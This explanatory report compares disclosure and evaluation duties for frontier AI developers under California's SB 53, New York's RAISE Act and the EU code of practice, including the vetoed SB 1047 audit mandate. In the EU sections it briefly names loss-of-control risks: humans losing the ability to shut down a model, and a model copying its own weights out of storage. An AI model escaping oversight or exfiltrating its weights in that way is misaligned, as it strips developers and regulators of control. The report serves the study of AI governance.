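# What frontier AI developers must disclose under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice

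## The three regimes, and the vetoed audit mandate that came before them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software, answer research questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. California, New York and the European Union have each drawn up rules on what these companies should disclose about severe risks, such as a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack on its own or escapes its developer's control.

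Outsiders know much less about these dangers than the developer does. The company holds the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the results of every test it ran and the records of what its staff do with the model. Everybody else has the finished product and whatever the company chose to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that public information rarely lets a reader see the exact conditions of a test, or tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some models never leave the company, so outsiders cannot test them. There is also good reason to keep some details secret, because a precise account of how a model might help with a chemical weapon would be useful to somebody who wanted one.

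### Four kinds of disclosure, and two kinds of outside check

Four kinds of disclosure recur in the rules:

- A safety framework is the developer's standing document on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It usually sets capability thresholds and describes what the company will do when a model reaches one.
- A report on a model at release covers a single model: what the risk assessments found, and what safeguards the company put in place. The state laws call it a transparency report, the EU code a Model Report.
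- A risk assessment of internal use deals with a model at work inside the company, for example writing the company's own code, whether or not the public ever gets it.
- An incident report notifies an authority that a model has caused serious harm, or that a dangerous failure of control has occurred.

Developers must publish some of these documents and send others only to an authority. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish the framework and the transparency report on their own websites. They must send incident reports and summaries of internal-use assessments to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and both are exempt from the state's public records law. Anyone can compare a published document with what the model does in use. A confidential filing can hold more detail than a company would publish,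 but only the authority's staff can question it, so its value depends on their expertise and time.

Outside checking also comes in two forms. In an external evaluation, people independent of the developer test the model's capabilities or safeguards. In a compliance audit, they check whether the developer does what the law and its own framework require. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test for bioweapons assistance before every release. An external evaluator would try to get that assistance out of the model. A compliance auditor would ask for the dated test records, interview the staff who ran the tests and find out who had the power to stop the release. The two checks can give different results, because a company that ignores its own framework can still produce a harmless model, and one that fully follows a weak framework can release a dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues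 use "audit" for work that combines both checks and relies on deep access to non-public information, which is more than most legislators have had in mind.

### Where the three instruments stand

| Instrument | Legal status | Signed or published | In force | Receiving authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Binding statute | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Statute, not yet in force | First version December 2025, final version 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services (DFS) |
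| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU) | Voluntary code under a binding law, the AI Act | 10 July 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025 | AI Office of the European Commission |

The RAISE Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that DFS had opened registration by mid-November.

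The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. If a developer of a model with systemic risk (the EU's category for the most capable models) doesn't sign the code, it must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

### Safety policies before there were safety laws

Much of this disclosure began as company policy. In 2023, when governments held their first AI safety summit, OpenAI was openly calling for powerful models to be licensed, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*. At the Seoul summit the following year, leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and many later published frameworks with thresholds that trigger safety measures.

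Anthropic's policy shows how such a threshold works. It required stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need these safeguards. In May, it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

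Here the framework changed what the company did, but the company itself had set the threshold, run the tests and interpreted the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such policies, gave Anthropic's policy 90% for sharing evaluation results with the public, governments and the company's own board. It gave the policy 50% for third-party replication of evaluations, because Anthropic promised to publish material and get input from experts but did not require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

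When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that publishing a framework was already best practice among the major developers, but that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

### SB 1047

The first serious attempt to turn these promises into law went well beyond disclosure. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, carried SB 1047 through the California legislature. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only the largest and most expensive models and addressed "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model's largely unsupervised conduct; and other harms of similar gravity.

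Before training began, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and build the means to shut it down fully, which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have needed a written safety protocol, specific enough for a third party to tell whether the company had followed it. It would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

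The bill required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and testing. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill prohibited both use and release, whereas a disclosure law allows a developer to describe a serious risk accurately and then use or release the model anyway.

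From 1 January 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor each year, with access to unredacted material, to examine its compliance with all of these duties. The auditor's report would have had to assess the steps the developer had taken, list any non-compliance and judge the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real power. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented something material would have faced civil penalties.

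This was a compliance audit, and it did not require the auditor to test a model. The auditor would still have had to look beyond the paperwork, because the audited duties included the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and an auditor could hardly confirm compliance with that ban without examining how the developer had judged the risk. Legislators added the audits during the bill's passage. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2024) lists them among the committee's proposed amendments, with a start in 2028. The text that reached the governor had them starting in 2026.

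The Attorney General could have sued over violations, seeking damages, punitive damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

### The veto

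Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider where a system was used, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

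Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a California-only approach might be warranted. His veto blocked the audit mandate along with the rest of the bill, although he raised no specific objection to the audits, the shutdown duty or the liability provisions. His complaint about model size is hard to treat as decisive, since the law he signed a year later uses the same measure of computing power to determine which models it covers.

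Others have given political explanations for the veto. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* (2025) attributes it to pressure from national Democratic leaders and to industry lobbying. The Center is not neutral, since Senator Scott Wiener's press release on the veto (2024) names its Action Fund as a co-sponsor of the bill. But the pressure is documented. Brandon Pho of Mission Local (2026) describes a letter in which eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical". OpenAI's leadership also opposed the bill. Pho reports that Wiener and others now regard the veto as a mistake.

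### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state find another approach (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. It released a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 submissions and published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June.

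The group took no position on any bill. It offered principles under the motto "trust but verify", which meant relying on developers' knowledge of their own technology while making sure that someone independent could check their claims. Its historical examples came from industries where nobody had checked. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they ran campaigns to cast doubt on it. Oil companies forecast global warming fairly accurately but told the public that the science was uncertain. The group was careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

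Bommasani and colleagues cited a 2024 index of 14 major developers, whose average scores were 47% for openness about risks, 31% for openness about measures against those risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use. The group wanted developers to publish more on all three, and on security and testing before release. It also wanted them to disclose how much time and access any outside testers had, whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to publish what they found.

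The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It advised starting with a narrow, clearly defined set of harms, so that trivial reports would not bury important ones, and widening the set with experience. It also warned that compliance can be poor even when reporting is mandatory, as studies of adverse drug reactions had found.

The group developed the "verify" half of the motto less fully. It called independent verification necessary, but it described evaluation by outside researchers in the most detail, because they are numerous, varied and free of commercial ties. Companies' terms of service often forbid such research, and researchers who expose flaws risk a ban or legal action. The group's remedy was a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for research in the public interest. A safe harbour lets people test a product they can already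 reach, but it does not give them the access to company records that SB 1047's auditors would have had.

Wiener took up the recommendations quickly. He already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and on 9 July he announced amendments requiring published safety protocols and incident reports. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), he presented the amendments as a way to level the playing field by codifying what leading developers had already promised.

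### The case for disclosure

The argument for starting with disclosure is that legislators do not yet know enough to do much else well. They may write the wrong remedy into law if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait for proof. Bommasani and colleagues took this "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific review of AI safety, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the same passage in its analysis of SB 53. Disclosure addresses the dilemma by producing the missing evidence while committing the state to little. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as relieving the dilemma "by generating more evidence about AI risks to inform future policies".

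Disclosure is also cheap. Developers produce most of the information for their own purposes, and Bommasani and colleagues write that sharing it is "considerably less costly because companies already possess it". Developers can publish what competitors already know with little commercial harm, and give the most sensitive material only to the government. Incident reports cost nothing until an incident occurs. Bommasani and colleagues also expected a competitive benefit from making safety practices public, because companies that fell behind their rivals would attract attention and careful ones could cite their record if sued.

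Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in the argument about cost, which is that disclosure can reveal only what the developer knows. A company that never looked for a danger has nothing to disclose about it. The later defence of SB 53 also comes from people close to its design. Singer and Cuéllar worked on both reports, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Even so, the 2026 report says that California will have to strengthen its means of evaluation and assessment.

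### The case against

Critics answer that disclosure laws leave developers to assess their own work. Brundage and colleagues wrote that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Critics can object without assuming bad faith, because the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company that is also racing to release it. A safety team under a deadline may be pressed to test less or sign off early, and close-knit teams also talk themselves out of doubts.

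In their view, publishing more would not solve this problem, because many of the important facts are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. An independent reviewer has to see them in private and report a conclusion that others can rely on, as a financial auditor does. There is some evidence that outside review works. When the British and American government institutes tested models before release, they found safety problems that the developers then fixed. That supports external evaluation more directly than compliance audits, and the developers cooperated with the testing.

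Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) applied the criticism to the law that California eventually passed. The group wrote that SB 53 holds companies to their own commitments but offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Bommasani and colleagues had already noted the wider danger that disclosure takes the place of real change, which scholars call "transparency washing". They proposed making documents public so that journalists, researchers and officials could act on them together, but this helps only with what the documents contain.

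The two camps are closer than this suggests, since three of the California Report's writers, including Bommasani, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. The harder disagreement is over timing. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit needs meaningful standards to measure a company against, and that the two most demanding levels of audit they describe are not yet feasible. SB 1047 would have had the same problem, because its audits were to begin in January 2026 but the state agency had until January 2027 to issue its first regulations. Early auditors might have had little to rely on beyond the statute and the developer's own protocol. Those would still have been of some use in a compliance audit, since an auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without a mature science of what the tests should be.

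## The EU code of July 2025: reports to a regulator and a conditional duty of external evaluation

The EU was putting binding duties into law while California's legislators debated SB 1047. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article gives little detail. For example, it requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days.

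Legislators left the detail to a code of practice. The AI Office put 13 independent experts in charge of the drafting, which began in July 2024. Two of the finished code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover every developer of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, covers only models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Nine of the experts wrote this third chapter, which sets out ten commitments and lists under each the provisions of the Act that it serves (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

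The commitments follow a model through its whole life. The developer writes a safety framework, identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable and puts safeguards and security in place. It reports to the AI Office on each model it releases, divides responsibility for risk among its managers and staff, reports serious incidents, keeps records and publishes some summaries. Every signatory must assess four risks:

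- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights or public health.

Beyond disclosure, the chapter allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. SB 1047 contained a similar ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the bill itself set that standard, whereas under the code each developer writes its own acceptance criteria and justifies them to the AI Office.

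Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office enforces against definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare between companies. Developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and in her view nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. That last claim is too strong for signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria, explain how they ran each evaluation and keep a record of key decisions for the Office to request. Her point about comparison is stronger, since two companies can set different thresholds for the same risk and both follow the code.

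### What a signature gives a developer

Commentators disagree about the legal effect of signing. Under Article 55(2) of the Act, a developer may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Only compliance with a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties that the standard covers. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that EU regulators "will assume" that developers who follow the code meet the corresponding requirements of the Act, which would amount to a presumption that the Act does not grant.

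Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the code, state in its objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Lawyers who read the final text agreed, including Technology's Legal Edge in *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and Crowell & Moring in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. In principle, a signatory could therefore follow every measure in the chapter and the AI Office could still find a breach of Article 55.

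Signing still has practical advantages. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* that, for signatories, it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the code, and that they benefit from "increased trust". A developer that does not sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing so with a gap analysis, which compares the developer's measures with those in the code. The developer may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how the developer works.

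The gap analysis makes the code more influential than its voluntary status suggests, because a company that refuses to sign still has to explain how its practices differ from the code. For example, the code sets deadlines for incident reports, but Article 55 does not. A non-signatory only has to report "without undue delay", but an official judging whether it delayed can refer to the code's deadlines. The Commission says the code creates no new obligations and only helps developers meet existing ones.

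The Commission formally approved the code on 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* describes the Commission's opinion that the code meets the requirements of the Act. The AI Board, where the member states sit, also confirmed that the code was adequate. According to Taylor Wessing's (2025) guide to the Act, the Commission could instead have imposed common rules on all developers if the AI Office had found the code inadequate or if the drafters had not finished by 2 August.

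According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code (2026), for the first year the AI Office would treat a company that had signed the code but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith, and would not reproach it for violating the Act. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

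A company can withdraw its signature at any time. It can also leave out a chapter, but then it loses the benefits of signing for the duties that chapter covers. If the AI Office updates the code, signatories must decide whether to sign the new version, and some might decline if it were much more demanding.

### Who signed and who refused

In September 2026 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

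Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code appeared, that it would not sign. Khayat, in *AI Act*, describes the refusal as categorical. The company remains subject to Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that it offers in the EU. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list of signatories.

The number 21 overstates how many companies actually follow the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission says the chapter is relevant to only a small number of developers, but other companies may also sign it. The list of signatories also changes. The Commission included Accexible in April 2026, but the company was no longer listed in September. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is supposed to ensure that they apply the code consistently.

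### The framework, and when the AI Office must have it

The safety framework, which the code calls the Safety and Security Framework, covers all of a developer's models with systemic risk. It must include:

- the points during a model's life at which the company will run extra, lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training
- the criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, with the safeguards that the company would need at each level of capability
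- estimates of when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on decisions to proceed, and how
- who in the company is responsible for what.

A company must define measurable levels, which the code calls systemic risk tiers, for each of the four risks that every signatory must assess. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. Otherwise a company could describe only the dangers it has already dealt with. The forecasts serve a similar purpose by giving the AI Office some warning of when a company expects to need stronger safeguards. They can be ranges or probabilities, and the company must state its assumptions.

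A developer must confirm a new framework, which means completing its own internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, the Act's term for first making it available in the EU. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. A company that used all the time allowed would therefore deliver its framework about a week before release.

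In a week, officials can read the document and ask questions but can hardly test its claims. The AI Office does not have to approve the framework before the release.

After releasing a model, the developer must assess its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has grounds to think that the framework no longer works or that the company is not following it. The assessment covers whether the framework is adequate for the models the company expects to have over the next 12 months. The company must also identify and explain every instance since the last assessment in which it did not follow the framework.

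This resembles the compliance audit in SB 1047, with the large difference that the company audits itself. The code also doesn't require the company to send the assessment to the AI Office. The Office automatically receives the framework and any updates, with a log of what changed and why for each update. It can also ask for records of the company's processes and key decisions. A company that found a lapse and corrected it without changing the framework might have nothing to send unless the Office asked.

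### The Model Report

The Model Report is the most demanding document required under any of the three regimes. Developers submit it to the AI Office, and it covers one model, or several if their risks can only be understood together. Its contents fall under five headings.

| Part of the report | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|
| The model | Architecture, training method and data in outline, capabilities, expected uses, the versions on offer, the rules it is meant to follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message) |
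| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, what would make that judgement wrong, and who or what influenced the decision |
| Evidence | Risk estimates, all relevant evaluation results and how the company obtained them, safeguards and their limitations, security measures, and plans for the next six months |
| External reports | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for having used no outside evaluator |
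| Changes in the wider risk landscape | For example, a new training method that makes models much cheaper, or reasoning that humans find harder to read |

Some of these details are meant to stop a developer from presenting its results selectively. The code requires "all results" of the evaluations that bear on systemic risk, along with how the developer prompted and equipped the model, since a model that lacks the right tools can look much less capable than it is. The developer must also attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that an official can see whether a model failed a task because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to try. If the AI Office asks for more samples, the developer must provide a sufficiently large number.

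The company must also state the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Suppose it argued that a model was safe because the model could not complete a cyberattack without expert help. Evidence that novices had started using the model to complete cyberattacks would undermine that argument, and the company would have to revise the report.

Developers must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may remove only what national security law requires them to remove, so commercial secrets stay in the report, and the Office must protect them under the Act's confidentiality rules. Small and medium-sized companies may supply less detail.

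A developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, roughly three weeks after release, if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding and the changes in the wider risk landscape, but not the test results. The Office may therefore receive a company's reasons for thinking its model is safe some weeks before it sees the evidence. The drafters made this concession "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", and it helps developers who finish their documentation after their product. The company must still complete the assessment before release.

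A signatory's framework must take account of models that the signatory uses internally, and the duty to proceed only when risks are acceptable covers development and use as well as release. But the Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so a model that a company kept for its own researchers would not require one. The report on a later model would still have to describe techniques and assets, including other AI models, that the company meant to use to develop that later model further.

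### Updates, and what the public gets to see

A developer must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think the case for the model's safety has materially weakened. Further training, new tools, new uses, a serious incident or a better method of testing can be grounds. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before customers get the changed version. The AI Office must receive the update within five business days of the developer approving it, with the same possible extension of up to 15 business days.

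For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe. The six-month rule covers gradual changes that a company might not have thought worth reporting individually.

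The public is entitled to much less than the regulator. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment. The measure sets no deadline for publication.

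The EU's approach is nearly the reverse of California's, where the main documents are public. Under the EU code, companies give officials nearly everything but publish information only if necessary, a judgment the company makes first. A researcher in Berlin may therefore learn more about a model from the document its developer publishes for California than from anything the code requires it to publish. The AI Office can see failed tests and raw outputs that journalists won't see, if it has the staff to review them.

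Signatories must also maintain a more detailed file on each model's architecture, integration into products, evaluations and safeguards. They must keep it for at least ten years after release and hand it over on request.

### Serious incidents

The code sets four deadlines for an initial incident report, all counted from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
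|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the removal of a model's weights from secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Indirect involvement of the model in the harm, or a reasonable suspicion of it, is enough to require a report. Cybersecurity breaches include an outsider stealing the weights and a model copying its own weights out of storage. One death is enough to require a report. The drafters allowed more time to report a death than a breach, presumably because a breach can spread while officials wait and because it takes longer to establish how a chatbot contributed to someone's death. Developers may miss these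 deadlines only "in exceptional circumstances".

The reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that is slow to trace an attack to its model has longer to report it. The code partly addresses this weakness by requiring signatories to search for incidents. They must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report problems. Even so, a developer with poor logs might, in good faith, not know about an incident for weeks.

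In the initial report, the developer gives the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also says what it has done or intends to do, and what it recommends to the authorities. It can say that it does not yet know something. Until the incident is resolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report no later than 60 days after the incident is resolved. That report analyzes the root cause, including what the model produced, the inputs that led to that output and any safeguards that failed.

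The developer sends these reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, and keeps its records for at least five years. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, requires no separate report. The developer may still have to reassess its framework or update a Model Report after a near miss, and its report on a later incident should include any related pattern of near misses.

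act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the commitments on incidents as binding obligations, while reminding readers that the code is voluntary. The two can be reconciled. The duty to report is binding on every developer of a model with systemic risk, and the day counts are a method of meeting it that signatories have accepted.

### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5, the code's main provision on outside checking, requires a signatory to have adequately qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before releasing it, in addition to running its own tests.

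Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are examining, skill and experience in testing models, and sound information security. If they need to see confidential material, they must also agree to protect it. An expert on viruses who has never tested a language model would not qualify alone. Evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and the developer does not control their conclusions.

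The developer must give external evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Depending on the risk, access can extend to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer), its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. That version is important because an evaluator who gets only refusals learns that the safeguards work on those questions, but little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their express permission.

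The evaluators' findings do not bind the company, which could release a model that they considered unsafe. But it must tell the AI Office whether and how the findings influenced its decision to proceed. The Model Report includes the evaluators' reports where these are available and confidentiality allows, and the evaluators keep control over publication of their findings.

#### Models similar to ones already judged safe

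A developer need not use outside evaluators for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on that risk. To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm. Second, it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Third, no known difference between the two models, for instance in architecture or safeguards, would materially increase the risk. Small gains in capability do not disqualify the new model if they leave the risk materially unchanged.

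The reference model must either have gone through the code's full assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the model in detail. Companies rarely know a rival's model that well, so they usually cannot rely on a claim that their own model is no riskier than a competitor's. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

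This exemption is sensible for a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model, because a second month of testing would reveal little. It should not cover a new flagship model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors. The difficulty is with models between these two cases. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference model without having had any external evaluation. A developer could compare a second model with that one, and a third with the second, treating each gain as minor. The required safety margin limits this drift, but the developer makes the comparison itself, and the AI Office sees the justification only in the Model Report.

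If the reference model later proves unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference or carry out everything it had skipped. The new model can stay on the market in the meantime, unless the developer's own assessment shows that the new model's risks are no longer acceptable.

#### When nobody suitable is available

The other exemption applies if a developer looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It can then go ahead without them if it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. The Model Report must explain why the exemption applied.

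A provision like this was probably unavoidable in 2025, when few organisations could do the work, but it leaves a company to judge whether its own search for evaluators was good enough. The AI Office has since begun to tighten the duty without changing the code's text. In July 2026 it held a workshop on a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that the Office chose 20 organisations to take part, partly for their experience in evaluating these models, and that experts from 19 attended.

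Because the regulator knows of so many experienced organisations, a developer will find it harder to argue that none was suitable, although any one of them may be fully booked or lack expertise in biology. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and management independence. A developer usually pays for an evaluation, and an evaluator with few other customers may come to depend on the fee. The Office published its answers in October and describes them as its current views, which may change.

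#### Access after release, and the missing audit

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including a version with minimal safeguards. The exemption for similar models applies here too. The company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and it may not retaliate against them for testing or publishing as long as they follow certain rules, such as not misusing customers' data. It can ordinarily delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. These protections resemble the safe harbour that the California Report recommended for outside researchers, but they cover only evaluators the company has selected.

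The code does not require signatories to hire a compliance auditor. A signatory must put someone in charge of assurance, which means telling its board or a similar body whether its risk management is adequate. That person can rely on an internal audit team, with external assurance "as appropriate". The code calls for outside security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate. A European Commission report published in October 2026, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, identifies this division of responsibilities as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification and offers a detailed checklist for it. The checklist may help a company organise its own oversight, but it does not give outsiders the right to inspect the company.

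### From the first draft to the final text

Drafting took about a year and involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The first draft, published in November 2024, arranged the duties as measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators (KPIs), which would have given officials something specific to check for each duty. The European Commission (2024) said at the time that these should be proportionate to the risk, take account of a developer's size and leave room to adapt.

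The KPIs were gone by the third draft, in March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that stakeholders should not expect them back and that the drafters had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Companies would have to explain more, with fewer fixed targets to meet. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter. Each commitment in the final text covers a great deal, so the lower number does not by itself mean the duties are weaker.

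The loss of detail is better evidence of weakening. Paul, Weiss found in *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* that the drafters had "stripped back" the specifics of what a risk framework should include and relied more on general principles. The firm suggested that the Commission might hope that a consensus would emerge from the market. The glossary supports this reading, because it defines best practice as what developers of these models accept as the best way to manage the risk. The code also requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, which should prevent the whole industry from settling for a low standard, but somebody must first establish what the state of the art is.

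The sharpest public dispute was over which risks companies had to consider. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act complained to the Commission about the third draft. They were alarmed that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", Agence Europe reported in *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI Act MEP negotiators*.

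They got part of what they wanted. Under the final text, signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights and society, such as discrimination and risks to privacy and democratic processes, when they list possible systemic risks. If a company concludes that one of these is a systemic risk of its model, it must analyse that risk. But only the four risks listed at the start of this section are compulsory for every signatory. A company that sees no systemic risk to privacy, for example, need only describe how it reached that conclusion.

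In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that evaluators needed to look inside models, because testing only inputs and outputs could miss latent risks. Farrell worked at Pour Demain, a policy group. They also discussed how to allow this access without exposing the developer's secrets. The final appendix provides for much of what they asked for, including access to a model's internals and unsafeguarded versions, but only "as appropriate", and the developer must also weigh the security risk of such access.

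Smaller companies kept the lighter treatment promised in the first draft. The final Safety and Security chapter omits the third draft's appendix of recommendations to the AI Office. When the code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", which she meant as a reason to sign, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* (2025).

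### Changes since publication

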